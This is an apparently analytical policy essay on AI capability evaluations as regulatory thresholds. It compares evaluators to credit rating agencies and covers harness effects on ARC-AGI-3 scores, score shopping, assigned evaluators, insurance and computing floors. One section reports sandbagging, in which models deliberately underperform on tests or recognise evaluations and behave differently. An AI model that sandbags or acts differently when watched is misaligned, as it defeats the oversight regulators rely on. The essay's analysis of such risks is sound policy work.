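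Developers care about high scores. OpenAI declared an era of artificial general intelligence based on a 99.9% result for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A company that makes that claim to customers would find it awkward to tell a regulator that its model is mediocre.

The awkwardness mostly disappears if the regulator uses its own tests. Customers might care about coding and legal research, while the regulator wants to know whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Hardly any customer will pay more for a model because it scores 70 rather than 40 on hazardous biology. The developer can then advertise a very high coding score to customers while hoping for a very low biology score from the regulator.

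How far separate tests break the link depends on the ability being tested. Companies pay for models that can find security flaws in their software, and attackers can use much of the same skill. A developer that wants to sell to security teams therefore can't easily pretend that its model is bad at hacking. The commercial incentive to score high should be stronger for cybersecurity than for biological weapons, where the regulator couldn't rely on it.

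A regulator could look for an implausible gap between the two sets of results. Since abilities tend to go together, a model that does very well in chemistry and medicine but fails at hazardous biology deserves a closer look. The gap wouldn't prove anything, because the developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data. In that case, the low score is correct and the developer has done what lawmakers presumably wanted.

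Even on one benchmark, the same model can get two different scores. OpenAI's 99.9% and a score of 62.7% were both genuine results for the same model.

### Low scores without false statements

A model's test score depends on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and prompting used to bring out its full ability. Suppose an evaluator runs a model with the default settings and reports both the settings and the score of 55 accurately. With another two weeks of work, the model would have scored 65 and been placed in a higher tier. When the American government sued S&P over its mortgage ratings, it could cite emails in which staff complained about massaged numbers, but an evaluator that stopped early would leave no such evidence.

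ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, shows how large the effect can be. The model has to work out the rules by playing, without instructions. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

In July 2026 OpenAI was surprised that its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software around the model. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

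The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to the technology site The Decoder. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but a test with the developer's own settings is a better guide to what one model can do. A safety regulator mostly needs to know what a model can do, since anyone trying to misuse it will use whatever settings work best.

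The foundation later published results for GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness. The standard one lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The provider's version also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these figures for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting:

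| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model would be above a 60% threshold in seven of these twelve runs and below it in five. The run that scored 17.5% cost about $38,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, so a regulator that required evaluators to spend a minimum amount on computing wouldn't necessarily get a better test.

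The gap persisted in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's results, in which the model reached 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

OpenAI found the better settings in July because it disliked the score and looked for a reason for it. A developer that wanted a low score would have accepted 13.3%. S&P's analysts searched in the same one-sided way when the Vertical CDO failed their test. If developers searched this way for errors in a regulatory score, the remaining errors would mostly be ones that make a model look weak.

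Evaluators may also set the test criteria with the client. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps clients define what a good result is "a hundred percent of the time". This is sensible because her clients often want to test an unusual product, such as an AI system for drivers, for which no standard exists, but it would be a poor way to decide which legal duties a client has.

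### The lowest of several scores

Even with good elicitation, a score has some random error, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs and a different sample of questions would produce a slightly different result.

Suppose a model's true score is 62, the threshold is 60, and the test error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single evaluator will score the model below the threshold if the error is worse than −2 points, or two thirds of a standard deviation. The chance of this is about 25.2%, so the model has about a 74.8% chance of scoring above the threshold.

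If the developer hires three evaluators and submits only the lowest score, the model stays in the higher tier only if all three scores are above 60. If the evaluators' errors are independent, the probability of that is 0.748 × 0.748 × 0.748, or about 42%. The other 58% of the time, the model is placed in the lower tier even though each evaluator was honest and competent.

| True score | Below 60 with one evaluator | Below 60 with the lowest of three |
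|---|---|---|
| 61 | 37% | 75% |
| 62 | 25% | 58% |
| 65 | 5% | 14% |
| 68 | 0.4% | 1% |

An issuer can find a generous rating for the same reason. Shopping matters a lot for models near the threshold and hardly at all for a model at 68. It also protects the developer from bad luck. A model whose true score is 58 has a 25% chance of being placed in the higher tier by mistake with one evaluator, and less than a 2% chance if the developer can submit the lowest of three scores.

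The errors wouldn't be independent, since evaluators often use the same public benchmarks. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the chance that the model at 62 escapes falls from 58% to about 40%. Differences in elicitation raise that chance, because they can be far larger than 3 points and the developer may know in advance whose methods are weak. The developer can also run the tests itself before hiring anyone.

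Developers have already selected among scores to rank higher on a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies could test several private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high.

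Some variants were presumably better than others, so part of the gain from choosing the best was real. The leaderboard's operators also disputed some of the study's claims and said that its rules let every developer test privately. The study is still good evidence that developers will make many attempts when a rule allows it and a score is worth having. It is reasonable to infer that they would do the same to get a low score.

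A developer could play the equivalent trick on a regulated score by submitting a weak version of the model for testing and then selling a stronger one. Developers produce many versions during training and may keep changing the model after release, so the regulator would need to confirm that the tested version is the one on sale. Rating agencies seldom had this problem because a bond's terms don't change from week to week.

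### Sandbagging and models that notice tests

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer could train a model to do badly in the subjects that a regulator tests. A model could also sandbag without anyone intending it to. In experiments, researchers have got models to underperform on selected subjects while doing well on others. Some models have also done worse without being told to, when they had information that a high score would lead to something they were trying to avoid.

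Models can often tell when they are being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra had. This matters most for tests of behaviour, where a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. A model that notices a capability test may still do its best, but one inclined to sandbag could deliberately underperform only when it is being tested.

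An ordinary low score then becomes hard to interpret. Mowshowitz notes that the new models did slightly worse on some of OpenAI's biological tests, and he worries about sandbagging, though more for general reasons than because of those scores. A small drop could easily be chance, or a side effect of training the model for something else. But if the score determined a tier, the developer would benefit from the drop whatever its cause, and would have little reason to investigate.

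Credit ratings offer no precedent for an AI system that can detect a test and behave differently during it. A company can make its accounts look better for an analyst, and a bank can adjust a securitisation until it passes the rating agency's model, but a bond repays or defaults in the same way whether or not an analyst is studying it. Rules that protected ratings from conflicts of interest would not address this problem.

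### Does the score measure the danger?

Even if a regulator removed every bias described so far, AI capability scores could still precisely measure the wrong thing. Supervisors can at least test credit ratings in an obvious way, by comparing an agency's grades with later defaults.

Capability scores have no comparable record, because the harms that worry lawmakers most are rare. Suppose 20 advanced models are in use for five years, which makes 100 model-years. If each model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of seeing none is 90%. If the annual risk is 1%, the chance of seeing none is still 37%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Among 1,000 companies, by contrast, a 1% default rate would produce about 10 defaults and a 10% rate about 100.

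Smaller incidents are more common and could provide some data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release. Such reports would help regulators learn which abilities cause harm, but they would be a poor test of an evaluator's scores, because a highly capable model with good safeguards may cause fewer incidents than a weak model with none.

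Users can also prove a capability score wrong, much sooner than the three years spent waiting for a default. If an evaluator concludes that a model can't do something, and a user gets the model to do it a month later, the evaluator was wrong. This check mainly catches scores that are too low, since a failed attempt doesn't prove that the ability is missing. Fortunately, scores that are too low are the ones a developer would like. But the check works only after release, and nobody should want the public to test for the most dangerous abilities.

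Besides a model's ability, risk depends on who can use the model, what its safeguards prevent, and whether anyone is trying to cause harm with it. Vanschoren made this objection to a tier based on general benchmarks. A credit rating directly estimates the chance of the event that bank capital is there to absorb. An AI rule that uses a capability score also relies on an inference from what a model can do to how much harm it is likely to cause, and no evaluator's track record tests that inference.

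It is not even clear which abilities the benchmarks measure. The ADeLe Team, a research group, compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those that their questions required. The best got a validity score of 40%, and nine got 0%. MMLU-Pro, which the Joint Research Centre's proposal would use to decide which models need further testing, got 17%. The group promotes its own method of describing what a test demands, so it has an interest in finding fault with other benchmarks. A test can also rank models well without measuring exactly what its designers intended, but a legal threshold, like a risk weight, needs more than a good ranking.

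A single number can also hide uneven skills. Suppose a regulator averages four tests, one of them in biology, and requires an audit for models that average above 60. A model that scores 62 on every test needs an audit. Another that scores 88 in biology and 48 on the other three averages 58, so its developer only has to register it. If the regulator is worried about biological weapons, it is auditing the wrong model. OpenAI avoids this problem by judging each area separately. It put both GPT-6.2 models in the same categories for cybersecurity and biology, but only Astra reached the High category for the ability to improve AI systems.

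More sophisticated averages can miss improvements that all the models share. The Joint Research Centre's method subtracts the average result on each benchmark before combining the benchmarks. Suppose every model improves by 30 points in biology over a year. When the regulator recalculates the formula with the new results, the average also rises by 30 points, and subtracting it removes the whole improvement. Every model is now more useful to someone making a weapon, but no score has changed. The ADeLe Team points out that methods of this kind can't detect an ability that nearly all the models have, because that ability doesn't distinguish them.

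Scores also go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). On the official setup, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% by July. GPT-6 Astra then reached 62.7%, and its successor reached 70.3% in November. A 50% threshold set in July would have covered neither of OpenAI's models from that summer, but a few months later it would have covered OpenAI's new flagship. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to plan for replacing the measure as well as updating the threshold.

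A model's score can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because someone may build better tools around it. GPT-6 Astra built its own maze solvers and planning programs when ARC Prize let it write and run code during the games. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when those no longer hold.

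The Basel rules check rating agencies using ten years of results. By the time an AI evaluator had a record that long, the models and tests that produced it would no longer be in use, and the methods probably wouldn't be either.

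## Ways to write a rule that uses outside scores

AI evaluators won't have ten years of results for a regulator to check, so a rule that uses their scores needs other safeguards. Lawmakers can change who picks the evaluator, who pays it and what it loses when it is wrong, and they can limit the legal effect of its scores. Financial regulators tried or at least debated versions of most of these ideas after 2008.

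### Taking the choice away from the developer

In 2010 Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed an amendment to the Dodd-Frank bill to stop issuers from picking their own rating agencies. It would have created a board under the SEC to assign an agency to each deal. According to *Credit Rating Agency Review Board* (Dyess, 2015), investors would have held a majority of the seats, and issuers, rating agencies and independent members would each have had at least one. The Senate passed the amendment by 64 votes to 35.

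If a board assigns rating jobs to agencies, a generous agency gets no more work than a strict one. The issuer also can't shop for a rating, as long as any extra rating it buys doesn't count under the capital rules.

House and Senate negotiators dropped the amendment when they merged their bills. Representative Barney Frank thought it left too many questions about the consequences unanswered, and Congress ordered a study instead. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act (US Code, *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*, 2020) gave the SEC two years to report. The SEC then had to set up an assignment system for securitisations, but only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", which in practice let it do nothing.

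The SEC reported in December 2012, five months late, and recommended a roundtable, according to the law firm Orrick. An SEC advisory committee discussed random assignment again in February 2020, and its members still disagreed about it, according to a summary by the trade group SFA (*Overview of FIMSAC Credit Ratings Subcommittee Meeting*, 2020). That June the committee voted 16 to 1 to recommend more disclosure by the rating agencies (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Advisory Panel Seeks More Credit Rating Agency Disclosures*, 2020). The SEC has never adopted an assignment system.

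One objection was that the board might assign an agency that didn't understand the deal. The think tank CEPR (2015) answered this well by asking why a bank would sell a bond that a professional at a major rating agency couldn't understand. According to HousingWire, the American Securitization Forum, an industry group, feared political pressure on the board, for example to favour ratings that would increase home ownership. David Jacob, who ran S&P's structured finance ratings from 2008 to 2012, told the 2020 meeting that assignment wouldn't stop analysts from wanting a better-paid job at one of the banks they rate.

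The board would also have needed a way to divide the work among agencies. A lottery would have given a careless agency as much business as a careful one. To reward past accuracy, the board would have had to measure it. Agencies might also have copied one another's methods, since an agency that is wrong along with all its rivals doesn't fall in the ranking.

A public body could assign AI evaluators in the same way. American insurance regulators have had some success with this, since the firms they hired predicted losses on mortgage securities well. But the worry about unqualified assessors is more serious for AI. Brundage and colleagues note that Apollo Research focuses on deception, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. A single lottery for all subjects could assign Apollo to test whether a model can help make a pathogen. The regulator could hold a separate draw for each subject, but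 some draws might have only one or two entrants.

Assigning evaluators also does little if developers still control access to their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings for fear of losing access to future models, so the law would also have to set the terms of access.

### Changing who pays

Assigning an evaluator doesn't determine who pays it. *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists seven proposals for paying rating agencies differently, none of which had been put into practice by January 2012. Some of the proposals' inventors saw little point in developing them further because they didn't expect regulators or legislators to be interested. Slightly more of the comment letters to the SEC opposed every alternative than supported the Franken board.

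Dyess describes a proposal by the legal scholar Robert Rhee to take a small part of the big three agencies' revenue and award it as a bonus for good performance. But an agency could ignore the bonus and win more business with generous grades. If those grades bring in an extra $50 million, a $10 million bonus doesn't remove the incentive to give them.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $19 billion would pay about $10 million a year, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate evaluators between companies.

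A fund like this would break the link between a particular score and a particular fee. But basing contributions on capital spending would be awkward, because a developer that rents its computers does little of it. A levy on total AI spending would be harder to avoid. Contributions should also be compulsory, since a company that can stop paying still has some influence over the evaluators. The evaluators would then depend on whoever runs the fund, but a manager with no model to sell has much less reason to want low scores.

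Brundage and colleagues consider several arrangements, including payment by insurers, by regulators and by the businesses that use AI. They don't recommend any, because there is little evidence on how well the arrangements work.

A milder approach is to let the developer pay but limit how much any evaluator depends on that developer for revenue. An American rating agency may not issue ratings for a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) refused to exempt Egan-Jones from this limit after an insurance company had asked the agency for an unusually large number of ratings.

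AI evaluators would struggle to comply with a limit on revenue from any one client. An evaluator funded entirely by developers' fees would need at least eleven clients, and there may not be that many developers of the most advanced models. The SEC faced the same problem when KBRA and Morningstar began rating commercial mortgage securities, because only a few firms arranged those deals. It exempted both agencies and extended each exemption twice. An AI regulator that did the same would waive the limit in the market that most needs it. The SEC's exemptions were somewhat safer than they look, though, because those ratings were public and the deals usually had ratings from other agencies too.

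### Supervising the assessors and suing them

The European Union requires rating agencies to register. To keep agencies from getting too close to their clients, it also requires issuers of complex securitisations to change agency every four years, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2009/1060*. According to the European Parliament's summary, this applies only to re-securitisations, which are securitisations of other securitisations, so the rule leaves out most of what agencies rate.

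When issuers rotate agencies, each agency eventually loses the client, however generous its ratings are. A Verizon executive told the 2020 meeting that many large companies rotate their agencies voluntarily, and Jacob thought making this compulsory might help. But the issuer still picks the replacement. At the SEC's 2013 roundtable, the head of a mortgage company suggested that no agency should rate two deals in a row for the same issuer. Dyess replied that the agency would try to please the issuer to win the deal after next. An AI evaluator barred from scoring two of a developer's models in a row would have the same incentive.

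EU law (text published by ESMA) also lets an investor claim damages from a rating agency that broke certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence, if the breach affected a rating. The investor must have reasonably relied on the rating and must produce detailed evidence of the breach. Verheij (2021), in *Credit rating agency liability in Europe*, concludes that this right has added little in practice. Its conditions are strict, few investors or issuers have used it, and it applies only to agencies registered in the EU. Verheij did not test whether it made ratings more accurate.

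In the United States, rating agencies had long avoided liability partly because courts treated ratings as opinions, which free-speech law protects. The Dodd-Frank Act increased their liability. The bills that led to the act would have made it easier to sue an agency for certain knowing or reckless failures in its research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*.

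Neither approach would transfer easily to AI. An investor can claim to have relied on a rating, but a hospital that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack has probably never heard of the evaluator that tested the model. A law that requires reliance would exclude the hospital. Recklessness is also hard to prove against an evaluator that used the default settings and disclosed this. Lawmakers could partly fix these problems by setting a minimum standard of elicitation, so that a victim could point to a specific breach.

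The regulator's remaining power is to refuse or withdraw a licence. The SEC barred Egan-Jones from rating government debt and asset-backed securities more than a decade ago (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt*, 2026). In August 2026 it declined to let the agency rate them again, and Egan-Jones responded by setting out how it planned to register. So regulators do use this power, though it is easier to use against a small agency than against one that rates half the market.

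A licence can also mislead if it is too easy to get. The software trade group BSA (2026) complained that California's IVO bill required no minimum experience and no independent validation of an applicant's methods. BSA also feared that companies would feel forced to buy voluntary audits because courts could consider them. Its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, and it prefers that companies assess their own products, but its complaint about qualifications is reasonable. California's agency can still address that complaint when it writes the criteria.

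### Competing verifiers or insurers

Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, thinks competition between licensed verifiers will improve their work. AI changes faster than legislation, so Fathom wants the law to set the goal of adequately mitigating catastrophic risk and leave the methods to the verifiers. A verifier with better tests can use them without waiting for Congress. If a verifier's work turns out badly, the government revokes its licence.

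In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) argues that the same competition will have the opposite result, with developers choosing lenient verifiers as issuers chose lenient rating agencies. The threat of losing a licence works only if the government can tell when a verifier has been too lenient. But if the government had people who could do that reliably, Weil says, it would have much less need for private verifiers.

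This is a strong objection, but it may overstate how much the regulator has to do. If the regulator repeats one assessment in ten, it needs roughly a tenth of the verifiers' capacity. Verifiers that want to keep their licences still have a reason to do every assessment carefully, because they can't know which ones will be repeated. But the regulator's testers must be at least as good as the verifiers', or they will miss the same things.

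Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million cyberattack, for an average cost of $10 million a year. An insurer that accepts a flattering assessment and puts the chance at 1% will charge about $5 million a year and lose about $5 million a year on average. The insurer therefore wants an accurate assessment from any evaluator it hires. Weil points out that fire insurers backed the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 for this reason. Insurers would reassess a developer when it began a major training run or let anyone download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

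However, Weil accepts that insurance doesn't price the largest catastrophes. Suppose the model also has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, for an average cost of $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion can't pay more than that, so its average cost is only $10 million a year. A precaution that costs $50 million and halves the chance of the catastrophe would save society $500 million a year on average but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer has no financial reason to insist on it.

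Weil responds that many precautions reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses, such as better security against theft and closer monitoring of AI agents. For precautions that reduce only catastrophic losses, he suggests making all leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. Courts could also award punitive damages for near misses. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight.

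Having money at stake doesn't guarantee good judgement, even about losses short of a catastrophe. AIG had its own capital at risk when it sold credit protection to banks, and the government still had to rescue it. Weil acknowledges that insurers need adequate capital and that developers should bear part of each loss. But he argues that the government could oversee insurers without AI expertise, which is doubtful. The government would have to decide which developers need $1 billion of cover and which need $20 billion, which is again a tier rule. It would also need to know roughly how much an insurer could lose.

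For harms that happen fairly often, Weil has the better argument, because claims would expose a bad assessment even if no one in government spotted it. For catastrophes, neither plan can rely on waiting for evidence. Fathom wants the government to be able to press companies to fix problems before a disaster is imminent. Weil and Bri Treece of Fathom both contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which takes no position on payment.

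### Which score should count

Even if evaluators are well paid and independent, a developer that can discard results will submit the lowest score, so the rule should require it to disclose every evaluation it commissions. American bond issuers must already disclose when they hire an agency and don't use its rating, according to SFA. An AI rule could go further and make the developer register each test before it begins, along with the evaluator and the settings. Otherwise the developer could stop a test that was going badly and call it a trial run. Registration wouldn't cover the developer's own private tests, from which it may learn in advance which evaluator is likely to give a low score.

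Once the regulator has several scores, it needs a way to combine them. With the same threshold of 60 and the same random errors as in the earlier example of three evaluators, a model's chance of ending up in the higher tier depends on which score counts:

| Score that counts | True score 58 | True score 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of three | 2% | 42% |
| A single score | 25% | 75% |
| Middle of three | 16% | 84% |
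| Average of three | 12% | 88% |
| Highest of three | 58% | 98% |

If the errors are purely random, averaging the scores is fairest. Using the highest score catches nearly every model whose true score is 62, but also more than half of those whose true score is 58.

Capability tests tend to underestimate models, because a weak effort can miss an ability that a model has, but no amount of effort can bring out one that it lacks. If one evaluator gets 50 with the default settings and another gets 66 after a month's work, the true score is probably close to 66, and the average of 58 is a poor estimate. The main exception is a model that has seen the test questions in training. A sensible rule would therefore use the highest score that the regulator can reproduce with fresh questions. It would also fix the number of evaluators, because a developer that knows the highest score will count otherwise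 has an incentive to hire only one.

### Floors, margins and expiry dates

A rule can also let a score raise a model's tier but never lower it. Under Basel's due-diligence rule, a bank's own checks can likewise raise a loan's risk weight but not lower it. The AI version needs something else to set the starting tier, such as a threshold for computing power or spending. A developer above the threshold gains nothing from a low score, so it has no reason to arrange one.

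This gives up some accuracy. Brundage and colleagues explain that the computing power used in a model's initial training has become a worse guide to its ability, because later training and the computing used to answer each question now matter more. A developer could stay below a limit on initial training and use more computing power at those later stages. Total spending is harder to disguise, but a rule based on it would miss a cheap model that specialises in something dangerous. A score could identify that model, but only if the law requires somebody to test it.

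Margins help with small errors. If the lowest of three scores counts, starting the higher tier at 55 instead of 60 cuts the chance that a model with a true score of 62 will avoid that tier from 58% to 3%. But a harmless model at 57 then has a 42% chance of landing in the higher tier, up from less than 1%, and developers will start aiming for 54. It would be better to use the margin to trigger another test, or to increase the duties in small steps, as Basel's current rules do for securitisations. No reasonable margin can make up for bad elicitation, which changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 30 points.

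Expiry dates deal with scores that were right when the evaluator gave them but may no longer be. Without one, an old score can stay in force after the evaluator has reason to doubt it, as S&P's existing mortgage ratings did when it tightened its model in 2006. An AI score could lapse after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model. The model would then return to the higher tier until somebody tested it again, which would give the developer a good reason to book the next test in time. For detecting changes that a developer doesn't report, Brundage and colleagues point to stampr-AI, a project that checks whether an online model still behaves like the one it recorded earlier. Expiry is much less useful once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

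### Tests run by the government

The government could also run the tests itself, which would remove the fee and the developer's choice of evaluator. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares tests designed by government institutes, contractors, grant-funded organisations and developers. Government institutes are more independent and can use classified information, but they cost taxpayers more and do little to help other evaluators grow. Developers have the most expertise and the strongest conflict of interest.

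The subject of a test should probably decide who runs it. Private organisations can't handle the most secret material on weapons, so a government institute is the obvious place for tests that need it. Thurnherr and colleagues note that many biological tests don't need such material, such as those that measure how well a model helps with laboratory methods. Outsiders could design these tests, and the government could repeat some of them.

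Government testers could face political pressure too, for example to keep a leading national developer in the lower tier. Publishing the methods and letting outsiders repeat the less sensitive tests would make such pressure harder to hide.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Three licensed evaluators would give it scores of 57, 61 and 64, and a model in the higher tier needs a security audit before release. Three versions of the rule treat it differently:

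- **Developer's choice.** The developer submits one score from any licensed evaluator. A score of 60 or more puts the model in the higher tier.
- **Assigned tests.** A public body picks two of the evaluators at random, and the higher of their scores counts.
- **Computing floor.** Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations starts in the higher tier. A score of 60 or more can also put a smaller model there. Only the regulator can move a model down, after running its own test.

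Under developer's choice, the developer submits the score of 57 and releases the model without an audit. Under assigned tests, the model needs the audit because any two of the evaluators include at least one that scores it above 60. If the public body had picked only one evaluator, the model would have had a one-in-three chance of avoiding the audit. Under the computing floor, the model needs the audit whatever the evaluators find.

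The computing floor looks like the safest of the three, but that depends on the facts. Better methods might let the developer build the same model with 8 × 10^25 operations, or the original training run might have been a disappointment, with evaluators' scores of 41, 44 and 47.

| Version of the model | Developer's choice | Assigned tests | Computing floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Lower tier | Higher tier | Higher tier |
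| Same ability, less computing | Lower tier | Higher tier | Lower tier unless somebody tests it |
| Same computing, weak results | Lower tier | Lower tier | Higher tier until the regulator exempts it |

Assigned tests produce the most sensible result in all three cases, but they require two competent evaluators for every model, including the weak ones. The computing floor is much cheaper to run, but it covers some weak models and misses some capable ones. A combination would probably work best, with assigned tests for every model near or above the floor and occasional checks on smaller ones.

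### What the safeguards cost

Testing takes time, and few people can do it. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations specialising in the safety of advanced AI had only a few hundred full-time employees in total. METR had between 21 and 50, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Suppose 20 models each need assessments by three organisations twice a year, and each assessment takes five people two months. Those 120 assessments would take 1,200 person-months, or 100 people working full time for a year. If the evaluators fall behind, either finished models wait or the regulator allows their release without testing. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI already allows for this by requiring independent evaluation only if the developer can find a qualified assessor.

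Requiring more tests would attract more evaluators, though not necessarily good ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sudden increase in demand could lead auditors to churn out poor work.

Stricter rules also produce more false alarms. Suppose 10 models out of 100 belong in the higher tier, and a cautious rule puts all 10 there along with 18 of the other 90. Developers then pay for 28 audits, 18 of them unnecessary. At $5 million each, the unnecessary audits cost $90 million. That may be a fair price for avoiding a catastrophe, but it still gives developers a good argument against the rule. Technically skilled regulators could reduce the waste by granting quick exemptions, though they might sometimes exempt the wrong model.

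Audit costs would burden small developers most. A $5 million audit is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. Some start-ups might not release a product. Insurance could have a similar effect, because insurers charge more when they can't judge a risk, and a new company has little track record for them to assess. Weil argues that premiums a developer can't afford deter work that isn't worth the risk. This is right only if the premiums reflect the danger and not just the insurer's lack of information. A spending threshold protects small companies better, but it also exempts the occasional small company with a dangerous model.

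Nearly all of these safeguards need a regulator that understands the tests, because someone has to set the threshold, reproduce the highest score, grant exemptions and decide when an evaluator should lose its licence. Brundage and colleagues would give part of this work to a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government approves, like the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. The nonprofit could probably pay better and move faster than a government department, but it would recruit from the same few hundred people as the evaluators it supervised.
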